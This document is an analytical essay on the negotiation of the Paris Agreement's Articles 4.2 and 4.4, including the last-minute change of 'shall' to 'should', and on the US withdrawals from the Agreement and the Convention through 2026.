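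Drafts of this provision were full of square brackets, which in UN texts usually mark wording that governments have not agreed. Under one October 2015 draft (UNFCCC, 2015), each country would communicate a target that it "shall" or "should" implement. Another draft from that month (UNFCCC, 2015) added "fulfil" to the choices and included a proposal that developed countries "shall" undertake commitments while developing countries "should" undertake contributions or actions.

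The UNFCCC's *Work on task on individual efforts* (2015) lists four options that negotiators had on 1 December, the second day of the Paris conference. One would have obliged every country to "prepare, communicate, maintain and implement" its target. Another provided only that countries "should" implement it. The option closest to the final text had two sentences, one about having a target and one about domestic laws, policies or other measures to support it.

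By the following night, negotiators had merged these options into one long sentence that kept most of the alternatives, according to the UNFCCC's *Work of the Spin-off group on Article 3 on [Mitigation]* (2015). The sentence still offered a choice between "shall" and "should" for domestic measures, and between implementing, achieving and carrying out the target. After a week of talks, the same choices remained in the 9 December version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015), so even the duty to take domestic measures could still have become a recommendation.

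### Why "implement" sounded like "achieve" to the United States

Bodansky reports that the United States thought a duty to implement was too similar to a duty to achieve. This is easier to understand given that the American NDC was a target of cutting emissions by 26–28 per cent. A government can implement an NDC that lists regulations by issuing them, but it is hard to say how it could implement an emissions target except by meeting it.

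The two duties would still have differed in some cases. Under a duty to implement, a country that adopted every policy it needed but then missed its target because of an economic boom would probably not have been in breach. But changing the verb did not help a president who might still need a new law from Congress to reach the target.

Werksman gives this as the reason a duty of result was "a step too far" for the United States. The same reasoning applies almost as strongly to a duty to implement. The EU's proposal was an obligation of conduct, but one the president might not have had the power to perform.

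### The compromise

Werksman, who negotiated for the EU, calls Article 4.2 the "main battle ground" over the legal character of NDCs. He describes a struggle between the United States and a group of "progressives", meaning the EU and other countries that wanted stronger commitments. Any weakening of the duty to suit the United States would weaken it for all countries. But he says an agreement that excluded the United States from the start was unthinkable.

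The EU tried to bind the United States to its target as tightly as possible and to persuade its own allies that the resulting compromise was worth having. The EU and the United States settled on an obligation of conduct, which was weaker than a duty to implement. The EU's negotiators reasoned that a duty to make an effort could still be meaningful if the text was precise and connected the effort to the NDC. Other governments could then check whether a country was taking steps towards its target.

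The Obama administration had been working hard to meet the pledge it made after Copenhagen, which helped the EU make the case to its allies. The EU could tell them that the new treaty would bind a future American government to pursue its target too, even if it did not reach it.

This was a reasonable way to explain the duty, but weak evidence that the duty would work. The pledge made after Copenhagen was not legally binding, so Obama's record showed how much a willing government could do without a legal obligation. It was little help in predicting how a reluctant government would respond to a legal duty.

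### Article 4.2 phrase by phrase

The final wording emerged between the afternoon of 9 December and the treaty's adoption on 12 December. The table below compares it with the earlier drafts.

| Final phrase | Alternatives in the drafts | Effect of the final phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "Each Party shall prepare, communicate and maintain" | "Maintain" was not agreed | Every country must have an NDC |
| "that it intends to achieve" | A target that it "shall" or "should" implement | Expresses an intention, without a duty to succeed |
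| "Parties shall pursue" | "Each Party"; "should"; "have in place"; "implement" | Countries must act |
| "domestic mitigation measures" | Domestic laws, policies or other measures | Leaves the choice of measures open |
| "with the aim of achieving" | "Designed to" implement, achieve or carry out | Connects the measures to the NDC, without a duty to achieve it |
| "the objectives of such contributions" | The contribution itself | Avoids a duty to carry out everything in the NDC |

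The final text uses "achieve", the strongest of the verbs, twice, but neither use requires a country to achieve its target. The phrase "that it intends to achieve" describes the kind of target a country must submit. Rajamani reads this as a good-faith expectation that a country means to meet its target. A government would go against that expectation by submitting a number it never planned to reach, but not by trying and failing to reach it.

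In the drafts of 1, 2 and 9 December, the duty to take domestic measures fell on "Each Party". A late change made this "Parties" in the treaty, which allows the argument that countries have this duty only collectively. Neither Bodansky nor Werksman says who asked for the change.

The word "aim" came from the Convention, where it had kept developed countries' 1992 target from being a legal duty. Bodansky notes that the Convention already obliged countries to pursue domestic measures. The new element in Article 4.2 was therefore the link between those measures and a country's NDC.

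This helped Obama because part of the test for joining without the Senate was whether the agreement went beyond what was needed to implement the Convention. The Senate had approved the Convention's duty to take measures and its non-binding aim, and Article 4.2 combined the same two elements.

The word "objectives" loosened the link further. Bodansky wonders what it means, since an NDC's objectives are evidently not the same as its specific contents. If a country promises a 30 per cent cut in emissions and plans to achieve it by building wind farms, the cut is presumably the objective, so the country could build nuclear power stations instead and still be pursuing it.

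A vague word was also practical because the same sentence had to cover very different NDCs. Werksman mentions the EU's target for 2021 to 2030, the American target for 2025, China's pledge to peak its emissions around 2030, and other countries' mixtures of policies. Some countries' plans depended on foreign money or on their own economic growth. A duty to achieve all of these would have been hard to apply even if every government had accepted it.

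### Why NDCs are in a registry

Negotiators also had to decide where to record the targets. Kyoto's were in an annex to the treaty. The 5 December version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015) listed several possibilities:

- an online registry kept by the UN climate secretariat, or the UNFCCC website
- one annex to the Agreement for all countries
- Annex A for developed countries and Annex B for developing countries

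The two annexes would have restored a formal division between the two groups of countries, which the United States had opposed since Kyoto. That option was gone by 9 December, leaving a choice between a registry and a single annex. Article 4.12 of the treaty provides for a public registry.

The United States, Canada, New Zealand and others preferred a registry because it would let countries update their NDCs quickly. Other governments worried that this would give countries too much freedom to revise their targets, perhaps even downwards. The 5 December draft listed possible grounds for lowering a target, such as an economic shock or an extreme natural event, but negotiators had removed them by 9 December. Article 4.11 allows a country to adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", and does not mention lowering it.

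A country can change its NDC in the registry without amending the treaty, and other countries do not adopt or ratify the NDC. Werksman thinks this reinforces the view that an NDC's content is not part of the Agreement and so does not bind the country. Rajamani, by contrast, thinks Article 4.2 anchors NDCs firmly in the Agreement and makes them an integral part of it, even though they are kept outside it.

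These views are compatible if "integral" means that the treaty could not work without NDCs. Countries report on them, experts review them, and every five years governments add them together to see whether the world is on course for its temperature goal. These steps do not make the number in an NDC a treaty obligation.

Recording NDCs in a separate registry made it easier to argue that they were not binding, but the verbs in Article 4.2 decided their legal status. A lease can oblige a tenant to pay the rent shown on a separate price list, even though the list is not part of the lease. In the same way, governments could have made the targets binding by writing that each country "shall achieve" the target recorded in the registry. They could also have put the targets in an annex and kept them non-binding by writing that countries "should" meet them.

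### The same method in other articles

About ten weeks before the conference, Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer, listed ways negotiators might settle their differences. They could soften the legal character of a controversial provision, or use "constructive ambiguity", such as a comma that allows two readings of a sentence. *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz 2016) collects examples of such devices from the climate talks. The drafters of the Paris Agreement used several of these devices outside Article 4.2.

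Many developing countries wanted a rule against "backsliding" so that rich countries could not replace their Kyoto targets with weaker ones. From 1 to 9 December, the drafts listed "shall", "should" and "will" as options for the provision that each new target goes further than the last. Governments chose "will" in what became Article 4.3.

The word "will" closely fitted the American position. Biniaz had said in September that there should be "an expectation" that targets would move forward, which is how Rajamani and Bodansky understand "will". For supporters of a stronger rule, "will" at least sounded firmer than "should". The International Court of Justice later gave the word more force than either lawyer had.

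The provision also leaves open how to measure progress. A country might show progress by promising a larger percentage cut, or by replacing a target for emissions per unit of economic output with a limit on its total emissions. No one is responsible for deciding whether the change is large enough.

The EU and the United States both wanted binding rules on information, accounting and reporting, so negotiators had less reason to soften them. Biniaz recalled that many of the Copenhagen pledges had been so unclear that it took months of workshops to find out what countries were promising. After the Lima conference, a group of negotiators who became known as the "Friends of Rules" began working on the problem. They thought the main talks were neglecting the rules in favour of the headline political issues. The group included negotiators from South Africa, the EU, the United States, Switzerland,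 New Zealand and Australia.

The duties to explain, account for and report on NDCs needed technical rules, but negotiators did not have time to write them all in Paris. Several articles therefore require countries to act "in accordance with" rules that the Agreement's members adopt later. Bodansky explains that these later rules can be legally binding if their wording is mandatory.

The verbs that the EU had failed to get into Article 4.2 also reappeared in these provisions. Article 13.7 requires each country to provide the information others need to track its progress in "implementing and achieving" its NDC, even though the country is not required to achieve it.

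Governments could agree to describe their targets in detail, but they could not agree on rules for the targets themselves. Biniaz had said that at least part of every target should be unconditional, because a country whose whole target depends on foreign money is not really accountable for anything. The 5 December draft included this as an option, together with a rule that targets be "quantified or quantifiable". South Africa objected to any requirement for an unconditional part. By 9 December, both rules were gone from the article on mitigation.

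Developing countries wanted new financial commitments. Werksman says that many of the traditional donor countries were unwilling, and constitutionally unable, to commit to specific amounts in advance. The wording of Article 9.1 suited both sides. Developing countries can point to the mandatory "shall", while donors can cite "in continuation of their existing obligations" to say that they owe nothing new.

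Bodansky concludes that the only new financial duties concern reporting. Developed countries must report every two years on the support they provide, but the treaty does not set an amount. It thus treats money much as it treats emissions.

The drafters handled support for cutting emissions differently. One option in the 9 December draft would have obliged developed countries to pay the "agreed full costs" developing countries incurred in meeting their mitigation duties. Article 4.5 of the final text kept the mandatory "shall" but did not say who must pay.

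### What does Article 4.2 require?

All three lawyers agree that a country must prepare and submit an NDC but does not have to achieve it. They disagree about the provision on domestic measures.

Bodansky sees little new in the provision. He points to the weak verb, the plural subject, the Convention's non-binding "aim" and the vague word "objectives", and concludes that no country has an individual duty to implement its NDC.

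Rajamani reads the provision as placing a binding duty of conduct on each country. She argues that the plural "Parties" follows from "Each Party" at the start of the previous sentence and is just a general reference to them all. Werksman also thinks each country must take "identifiable steps" towards its target. He advises reading the provision as written, with "shall" meaning "is legally bound to".

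Each reading suited one side in the negotiations. The Obama administration needed the new duty to be small so that it could say the president already had the authority to accept it. The EU had given up the word "implement" and needed to show its allies that it had gained something in return. Werksman had helped to sell the compromise, and Bodansky had advised an American policy institute on how the president could join. Their arguments still have to be judged on their merits, but it is not surprising that a text written to satisfy both sides supports two readings.

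Rajamani's argument that the duty is individual is stronger than Bodansky's argument against it. The measures must aim at "such contributions", and each country prepares its own. It makes little sense to say that all countries jointly have a duty to pursue Brazil's target. Negotiators did replace the clearer phrase "Each Party" with "Parties", which supports Bodansky. But the duty to account for NDCs changed in a similar way, from "each Party" in one option of the 5 December draft to "Parties" by 9 December, and Bodansky reads that duty as individual.

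Bodansky has a stronger case when he denies that countries must implement their NDCs. Negotiators had "implement" in several places in their drafts for weeks, but left it out of the final duty. Interpreting the duty as if it included the word would give the EU a requirement it had failed to obtain.

A country that publishes a target and then adopts no measures is therefore probably in breach, but a country may replace the policies in its NDC with others that could also reach the target. It is harder to judge a country that adopts a few measures that are obviously too weak, because Article 4.2 does not define how much effort is enough. The International Court of Justice had to supply a standard in 2025.

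### Whose limits shaped the text most?

Rajamani and Werksman appear to disagree about which countries' objections shaped the text. Rajamani names the United States, China and India as opponents of a duty to implement or achieve NDCs, and says the final text deferred to them. Werksman gives the United States the central role, because he thinks the emerging economies were already largely satisfied with the freedom to set their own targets.

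Rajamani advised the UN climate secretariat in Paris and describes the positions of all the main groups. Werksman negotiated for the EU and was directly involved in its dispute with the United States, so he may have given that dispute too much weight. But he was also well placed to know which government was still objecting to which words.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each verb is considered separately. China and India would probably have blocked a duty to achieve NDCs even if the US Senate had not been an obstacle. Werksman says that the EU and the other industrialised countries, like the United States, could not accept a stricter legal standard than the large developing countries did. So if China refused a binding result, they would have refused it too. The American limits would also have been enough on their own to prevent such a duty, because governments would not adopt an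 agreement that the United States could not join.

The choice between "implement" and the weaker wording depended more on the United States. Bodansky and Werksman both describe that dispute as between the Americans and the EU's side, and the final wording fits American needs closely, especially in reusing the Convention's "aim". It is less clear what China and India would have done if the United States had accepted "implement". Rajamani's account suggests they would have resisted, but she does not distinguish their view of that verb from their view of "achieve".

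Werksman's account also reflects its focus on December 2015. By then, China and India had less to fight for in Article 4.2 because they had secured the freedom to choose their own targets two years earlier in Warsaw. The United States had proposed that approach too, so it is difficult to credit to one side. China and India had as much influence as the United States on the decision not to make targets binding, but the United States had more influence on the wording governments used instead.

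## How did "shall" become "should" in Article 4.4 on the last day?

Article 4.2 requires every country to have a target but not to meet it. Article 4.4 covers the kind of target developed and developing countries should have. For a few hours on Saturday 12 December 2015, its final draft placed a legal duty on developed countries alone.

Delegates received the final draft early that afternoon as document L.9, the UNFCCC's *Paris Climate Agreement*. That evening they adopted a corrected version, L.9/Rev.1, the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Paris Agreement* (2015). The first sentence of Article 4.4 differs by one word, which is "shall" in L.9 and "should" in L.9/Rev.1.

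| Document | Opening of Article 4.4 |
|---|---|
| L.9 | "Developed country Parties shall continue taking the lead" |
| L.9/Rev.1 | "Developed country Parties should continue taking the lead" |

In both versions, developed countries are to lead "by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". An economy-wide target covers every sector, and an absolute target limits total emissions, not emissions per unit of economic output. In the article's second sentence, developing countries "should" keep enhancing their efforts and "are encouraged" to move towards economy-wide targets over time. That wording was already in L.9.

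### Two American objections

The United States objected to "shall" for two reasons, according to *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015), a report from the conference for the news service ClimateWire. The Obama administration believed the word would make developed countries' emission cuts legally binding, so the president would have to take the agreement to a Republican Senate. It also believed the word would restore the strict division between rich and poor countries that the United States had fought to remove.

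Stern explained the second objection in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019), while describing what his government wanted in Copenhagen. He accepted that countries would make different kinds of promises, because an economy growing by 9 or 10 per cent a year could not cut its total emissions without turmoil but could emit less than it otherwise would have. But he would not accept "legally binding rigorous rules for us and not for them". He added that China was always the developing country that worried Congress most.

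Changing "shall" to "should" in the first sentence dealt with both objections. Rich countries were still expected to do more than poor ones, but neither group had a legal duty to do what was expected of it. Changing "should" to "shall" in the sentence on developing countries would have made the duties more equal, but Obama would still have had a problem with Congress.

The United States accepted unequal wording in some parts of the treaty, such as a stricter rule for developed countries on reporting financial support. It pushed hardest for equal treatment on emissions, where a rule for developed countries alone would have left out the world's largest emitter.

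### The afternoon of 12 December

The table below shows the order of events and the kind of evidence for each. Accounts differ on the times by up to half an hour.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | French officials read Article 4.4 to the LMDC, with "shall" | The group's spokesman |
| About noon | Fabius presents the draft; Hollande and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, urge governments to adopt it | Public session |
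| About 1.30 p.m. | Delegates receive L.9 | The document and press reports |
| Early afternoon | Stern notices "shall" | Stern |
| About 3.30 p.m. or later | Kerry phones Fabius | Press report; Kerry confirmed his message |
| Afternoon | Obama and Raúl Castro, Cuba's president, phone the Nicaraguans | Unnamed sources |
| About 5.30 p.m. | Delegates gather, but the session does not start | Press reports |
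| Until about 7 p.m. | Negotiators confer on the floor of the hall | Press reports and participants |
| Shortly after 7 p.m. | An official reads out the corrections | Public session |
| 7.26 p.m. | Fabius brings down the gavel | Press report |

In an interview two days later, published as NHPR's *U.S. Envoy Calls Deal An 'Important Start' In Fight Against Climate Change* (2015), Stern said he found "shall" while leafing through a draft his team had printed. He knew the provision "inside and out" because he had helped negotiate it and had discussed it with the French, the Chinese and others. He said that if he had missed the word, someone else on his team of 25 would have caught it. An Australian report, The New Daily's *The gaffe that almost killed the climate deal*, credits the delegation's legal advisers, rather than Stern, with finding it.

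Kerry then phoned Fabius. The Tico Times' *Anatomy of a deal*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, puts the call less than four hours before the final gavel. At a press briefing that night, quoted by Lederman, Kerry summed up his position as "We cannot do this and we will not do this." He said Obama could not support the agreement unless the word changed.

The French reportedly warned that the deal might collapse if the United States reopened the text, because India and others also wanted late changes. Friedman reports that African countries were asking for special recognition of their continent's vulnerability, and some negotiators feared every other continent would then want the same. Stern shared this worry, saying in *Administration Officials Reflect on Paris Agreement* (Harvey, 2015) that some negotiators would see an opportunity in the word "shall", "whether it was a mistake or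 not a mistake".

Kerry met Chinese chief negotiator Xie Zhenhua, Indian environment minister Prakash Javadekar and others. Stern told Friedman that he spent the afternoon trying to convince sceptical delegates that the change was not a special deal for the United States.

The LMDC was not convinced. Its spokesman, Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, gave his account in Raman and Chiew's *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*. He said EU negotiators had asked his group to accept "should", explaining that the Americans had told them Congress would not pass an agreement with "shall". The group replied that it had already done a great deal to bring the United States on board, and that Congress was an American problem. It said it was ready to approve the draft as it stood, but if the Americans wanted a change, they should ask for it openly from the floor, and the LMDC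 would help resolve the matter.

Friedman reports that once delegates were in the hall, senior negotiators from Venezuela and China conferred as Europeans crowded around them. Kerry and Xie held another huddle near the stage with Stern, Fabius and Laurence Tubiana, the French climate ambassador. These and other consultations took about 90 minutes in all, according to Harvard Law School's *Architect of the Breakthrough*.

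### Why did China help?

Harvey reports, from Stern's account, that the United States worked with allies including China to fix the text. The New Daily article came from Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, which wrote that it had "been told" China played a significant part in lobbying other countries to allow the change. The ABC did not name its source. So there is good evidence that China helped, but much weaker evidence about what it did.

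China helped even though it belonged to the LMDC, whose spokesman called this wording a "super red line". The disputed sentence put no duty on China with either verb, and China wanted the conference to succeed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Challenges for U.S. Climate Policy*, Stern said that once China had announced its target jointly with the United States in 2014, it was no longer enough for China to escape blame if the talks failed. Keeping "shall" would have upheld a principle China cared about but risked leaving the United States out of the agreement.

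Nijar also said that "the Group of 77 and China" had accepted the "shall" text that morning. That phrase is the name of the main bloc of developing countries, so his remark does not show what the Chinese delegation itself had told the French. If Stern is right that he had discussed the paragraph with the Chinese, they may have expected "should" all along.

### Nicaragua and the "technical corrections"

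The ABC report says that Nicaragua, which opposed the deal, saw the dispute as a chance to make gains, and that both Obama and Castro phoned the Nicaraguans to get them to back down. It does not say who told the ABC about the calls.

It is certain that Nicaragua wanted to speak before governments adopted the agreement. Its minister, Paul Oquist, complained in the hall afterwards that Fabius had not acknowledged his raised flag. He said he had not meant to block the agreement, only to suggest improvements and explain why his country could not support the consensus. He had two main complaints:

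- Countries' targets would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when the 2°C goal required 40 billion.
- The COP decision ruled out liability or compensation for climate damage, in a paragraph that Raman and Chiew say the United States had introduced.

Neither complaint was about Article 4.4. A public debate over "shall" would have given Nicaragua a chance to demand other changes, although the American problem with the word did not cause Nicaragua's opposition.

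Climate conferences adopt agreements by consensus, so even a few objections can block an agreement. Stern recalled in the podcast that this had happened in Copenhagen in 2009. Leaders had agreed on the Accord, but enough other governments objected that the full conference only took note of it instead of adopting it.

Fabius avoided a debate by treating the change as a correction. He asked an official of the UN climate secretariat to read out a list of typographical corrections, one of which replaced "shall" with "should." According to Harvey, others added or removed a comma. Friedman writes that few people in the hall noticed the relief on the faces of State Department staff and veteran campaigners.

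The delegates were sitting as the Paris Committee, which was responsible for finalising the text. The committee sent the corrected text to the COP, which convened immediately and adopted it. After the applause, Fabius realised he had forgotten to use his gavel, picked it up and struck the podium.

Raman and Chiew later called the "technical corrections" a ruse. The secretariat made genuinely technical changes after the conference, which are listed in the UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement*. For example, it changed "percent" to "per cent" and "Article 9, 10 and 11" to "Articles 9, 10 and 11". None affected what a country had to do. The change to Article 4.4 may have corrected a typing error, but it also removed a legal duty, and Kerry had said that US membership depended on it.

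The way the change was made does not put the legal status of "should" in doubt. The official read out the change before governments adopted the text, so they never adopted "shall". The LMDC also knew what the Americans wanted, because the EU had asked the group for its agreement. Raman and Chiew report that developing countries that were unhappy with the change did not object during the session.

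Nijar still had a reasonable complaint about fairness. His group had accepted the draft as a balanced package, and the French then removed something it valued without the open discussion it had asked for. Fabius had good reason to fear that discussion, since it could have prevented an agreement, but he got his consensus partly by moving too fast for anyone to object.

### Where did "shall" come from?

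Fabius attributed the delay to a technical glitch caused by a tired drafter, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News. Kerry said the French had little trouble seeing that somebody had made a mistake, and that "they accepted responsibility for it".

Stern gave slightly different explanations in the days that followed. In his radio interview on 14 December he called the word "just a mistake", and he told Friedman it was clearly a clerical error. Later that week, in remarks reported by Harvey, he called its origin "a very interesting mystery". He said software does not automatically change "should" to "shall", so "somebody, somewhere in the French or secretariat system, decided to do that". These statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant that one person had chosen the word without the French presidency's approval. Stern's 2024 memoir spends four pages on the two words,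 according to Earth.Org's review, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement by Todd Stern*.

If Nijar is right, "shall" was in the text before the French distributed it, and they had used that text to win the support of his group, the LMDC. He said that the French presidency met the group on the morning of 12 December and pointed out parts of the text that went some way towards its demands on differentiation. French officials then read out Article 4.4 with "shall". The group found the wording "a little convoluted" but accepted it.

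This would not prove that the French chose the word deliberately. Article 4.4 treats rich and poor countries differently even with "should", because it expects absolute targets only from developed countries for now. An official could have presented the paragraph as a concession to the LMDC without noticing the wrong verb. Nijar was also speaking after his group had lost the argument. The other named participants did not describe the morning meeting.

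The earlier drafts weaken one of the American arguments. Stern told Friedman that "shall" had "never been in play at all". But in the UNFCCC's draft of 9 December, negotiators still had two options for this paragraph:

- Developed countries "shall undertake" economy-wide absolute targets, while developing countries "should" take more varied action.
- Developed countries "should continue to take the lead", and all countries should aim for economy-wide targets over time.

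The final sentence combines language from both options. "Continue taking the lead" comes from the option with "should", while "undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets" closely follows the option with "shall". A drafter joining the two could easily have kept the wrong verb. By Reuters' count, the final text used "shall" 143 times and "should" only 40 times, so a tired drafter was more likely to type "shall". This is only an inference from the texts, but it would explain the mistake as an accident.

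Stern may have been thinking only of the last few drafts, after negotiators had settled on a single version of the paragraph. Kerry more carefully said that every earlier text "had a different wording". This is true of the 9 December draft, but it does not show that everyone had agreed on "should".

The United States and France also had a strong reason to call the word an accident, whatever its origin, because that explanation gave Fabius a way out of the crisis. The Washington Post article says that their officials decided together, after Kerry's call, that the change had been accidental, so Fabius could correct it without reopening negotiations. The article gives no source for this and wrongly describes Article 4.4 as a section on financial obligations, so its details may be unreliable.

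The "shall" was still most likely an accident. The French had worked on the paragraph with Stern, and Kerry had said publicly a month earlier that the agreement would not contain binding targets. Deliberately adding one would have endangered the agreement Fabius had spent a year preparing. It is less clear whether the person who typed "shall" misread the instructions or preferred the stronger word.

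In *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues are not surprised that delegates describe the incident in contrasting ways. Participants came from different cultures, spoke different languages and had worked under pressure for days. Nijar and Stern could therefore both have been honest about what they thought the agreed text was.

### What would "shall" have required?

Wirth found no public document in which the American delegation explained its legal reasoning. The case for its position therefore has to come from the wording of the sentence, which combines taking the lead with undertaking targets.

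A duty to take the lead would have added little. Article 4.2 of the Convention, which the Senate had approved, already used "shall" to require each developed country to adopt policies to limit its emissions. Those policies were supposed to demonstrate that developed countries were taking the lead. Raman and Chiew quoted the passage in their report on the dispute, presumably to show that "shall" was nothing new for rich countries.

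The new element was "undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". To undertake something can mean to attempt it or to promise it, as Wirth points out with the help of a dictionary. He adds that a country's target need not be binding in itself. The sentence with "shall" therefore has at least two possible meanings:

- A developed country must have an economy-wide absolute target, but does not have to meet it.
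- A developed country must commit itself to the cuts in its target, much as under Kyoto.

Suppose a developed country promised to cut its total emissions by 30 per cent but managed only 20 per cent. Under the narrower meaning of "shall", the country would have complied because it had the right kind of target, but under the broader meaning it would have broken the treaty.

The narrower meaning fits the rest of the Agreement better. Under Article 4.2, countries submit targets that they intend to achieve but are not obliged to. It would be odd for governments to agree to that and then, two paragraphs later, oblige rich countries to achieve theirs. Article 4.4 also doesn't use "achieve" or "implement", the verbs negotiators had fought hard over.

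If the narrower meaning was correct, Obama might have been able to accept "shall" without the Senate's approval. The United States had already submitted an economy-wide absolute target, and Bodansky had written before the conference that a president could accept rules on what a target must contain. Wirth thought there was "some—and perhaps considerable—room" to argue that the administration was being too cautious. He noted that an executive agreement can even include a promise to make a binding commitment later. In 1980, for example, the United States and Canada agreed to develop a further agreement on cross-border air pollution.

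But even the narrower duty would have restricted later presidents. Countries submit new targets every five years, and a developed country would have had to choose an economy-wide absolute target each time. A president who replaced it with a target for emissions per unit of output, or for power stations alone, would have broken the treaty. Wirth also saw a problem with the word "continue", because a binding promise to keep taking the lead might have needed powers that Congress had not granted.

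The administration could not count on others to choose the narrower meaning. Opponents in Congress would have had reason to argue for the broader one, and the State Department had assured Senator Corker in October that it was not seeking binding emission targets. On the evening of 12 December, Kerry told Fox News that the agreement did not need approval from Congress because it had no mandatory reduction targets. With "shall" in Article 4.4, he would have had to defend that claim by explaining what "undertaking" meant.

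The United States would have objected to the unequal treatment even if Congress had not been an obstacle. Under either meaning of "shall", a developed country with no absolute target would have been in breach, while China could have kept its target for emissions per unit of output indefinitely. With "should", a developed country that submits a weaker kind of target goes against a recommendation, but that alone does not breach Article 4.4.

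## What did the split gain and cost after 2015?

Countries joined the Paris Agreement quickly. The United States joined in September 2016 on the president's authority alone, and as Werksman notes, the treaty took effect less than a year after governments adopted it. Kyoto took more than seven years. Nearly every member submitted a first NDC, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto. In December 2018 governments finished most of the "rulebook", the detailed instructions for reporting emissions and tracking progress. Werksman thinks these rules made the treaty stronger in practice.

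The round of targets for 2035 went less well. Countries were supposed to submit them nine to twelve months before the November 2025 conference. By September 2025 only 60 countries, producing 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced a target, according to the Mail & Guardian. Business Today (2025) reported that this was less than a third of the membership. A year later the share had risen to about two thirds of all countries, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

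The split brought almost every country into the system, but making a procedure binding did not ensure that countries followed it on time. Submitting a target is one of the treaty's binding duties and among the easiest to perform, yet most governments were late. The compliance committee could do little except open cases and write to them.

### How the United States left, came back and left again

| Date | Event |
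|---|---|
| September 2016 | Obama joins the Paris Agreement by executive action |
| 1 June 2017 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a member again under President Biden |
| 27 January 2025 | The UN receives notice of a second exit, after an order by Trump |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |
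| 27 February 2026 | The UN receives notice that the United States is leaving the Convention |
| 27 February 2027 | The exit from the Convention takes effect |

A UN spokesman quoted by 21st Century Chronicle gave the dates of the first exit and return. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the second exit, gives the date as 27 January 2026, although some press reports said 20 January.

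Under Article 28, a country can give notice of withdrawal only after three years of membership, and must then wait another year to leave. In Trump's first term, this delayed the American exit until the day after the 2020 election. Biden brought the country back on his own authority after only three and a half months outside. By January 2025 the three years had passed again, so the second exit took only one year. The clause therefore gives much less protection against a new president who wants to leave once the country has been a member for three years.

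The United States could easily join, leave and rejoin the Paris Agreement because a president could do each alone. Obama had needed an agreement he could accept without Senate approval. If the Senate had approved Paris as an Article II treaty, it might have been unclear whether Biden needed 67 Senate votes to rejoin.

Wirth warned in 2016 that avoiding binding commitments came "at a potentially high price" because it could make American promises less durable. Events have confirmed that those promises were fragile, but they are weaker evidence that binding targets would have lasted. Trump could legally have stayed in the Agreement and ignored the American target, but he formally withdrew twice. The same withdrawal procedure would have been enough to free the United States from a binding target.

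The Convention is better evidence of how much Senate approval helps an agreement last. The Senate consented to it in 1992 without opposition, so it had the broad domestic backing that Werksman expected to help agreements survive a change of government. The United States stayed in the Convention through Trump's first term, but in January 2026 he ordered the country out of it and more than 60 other agreements and organisations. Senate approval may have delayed the withdrawal, but the first Trump administration could equally have left the Convention alone because its requirements were modest.

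In 2025, before its exit from either treaty took effect, the United States failed to submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*. It also skipped important meetings. Canada had kept reporting on time after it rejected its Kyoto target, but a government that opposes the whole system may also stop reporting.

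### What does losing the Convention change?

Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026 described withdrawal from the Convention as ceasing to participate or provide funds, which left some doubt about whether the United States would formally leave. The notice of withdrawal followed on 27 February. It takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the United States is still a member in December 2026. Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that the United States will be the only country ever to have left.

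Only members of the Convention may join the Paris Agreement. In 2021, Biden just had to send the UN a document and wait 30 days. A president taking office in January 2029 would first have to rejoin the Convention, which takes 90 days, and then wait another 30 days to rejoin the Paris Agreement. Nevitt and Patel therefore estimate that the whole process would take about 120 days.

A later president's authority to rejoin matters more than the delay. Obama's lawyers had relied partly on the argument that Paris imposed no obligations beyond those needed to implement the Convention, which the Senate had already approved. If that approval lapses when the United States leaves the Convention, a later president could no longer use that argument to rejoin Paris and might need Senate approval again to rejoin the Convention.

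The law professor Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 approval does not lapse, because it authorised the president to make the United States a member and did not limit that authority to a single, unbroken membership. Nevitt and Patel find this the most likely and best-supported route to rejoining, but add that Congress could block it by passing a law cancelling the 1992 resolution. A president might instead ask for a new Senate vote, ask both houses of Congress to approve, or try to rejoin on the president's own constitutional powers.

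Other experts think the exit annuls the Senate's 1992 vote, so a president would again need two thirds of the Senate to rejoin, according to Grist. Michael Gerrard, a professor of climate law, told Inside Climate News, in *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether*, that this question is unsettled, as is whether a president acting alone can leave a Senate-approved treaty. Courts have repeatedly declined to rule on such withdrawals. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan without deciding whether he had the power to end it.

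Galbraith's argument fits the wording of the resolution, and courts would probably be too cautious to rule against a president who relied on it. But the president would take a legal risk that Biden did not have to take, and opponents in the Senate would have a serious argument that they had been bypassed.

The non-binding targets would make it easier in one respect for the United States to return. Nevitt and Patel note that the Trump administration has also repealed the endangerment finding, the EPA's formal judgement that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Without that finding, a president could hardly promise to meet a binding national target under existing law. Under Paris, a new government could submit a target without being legally bound to meet it, resume reporting and begin to rebuild its policies.

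The US federal government sent no delegation to COP31, held in Turkey in November 2026, but many lawmakers and governors went after the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections. They promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*), though Trump remains president until January 2029.

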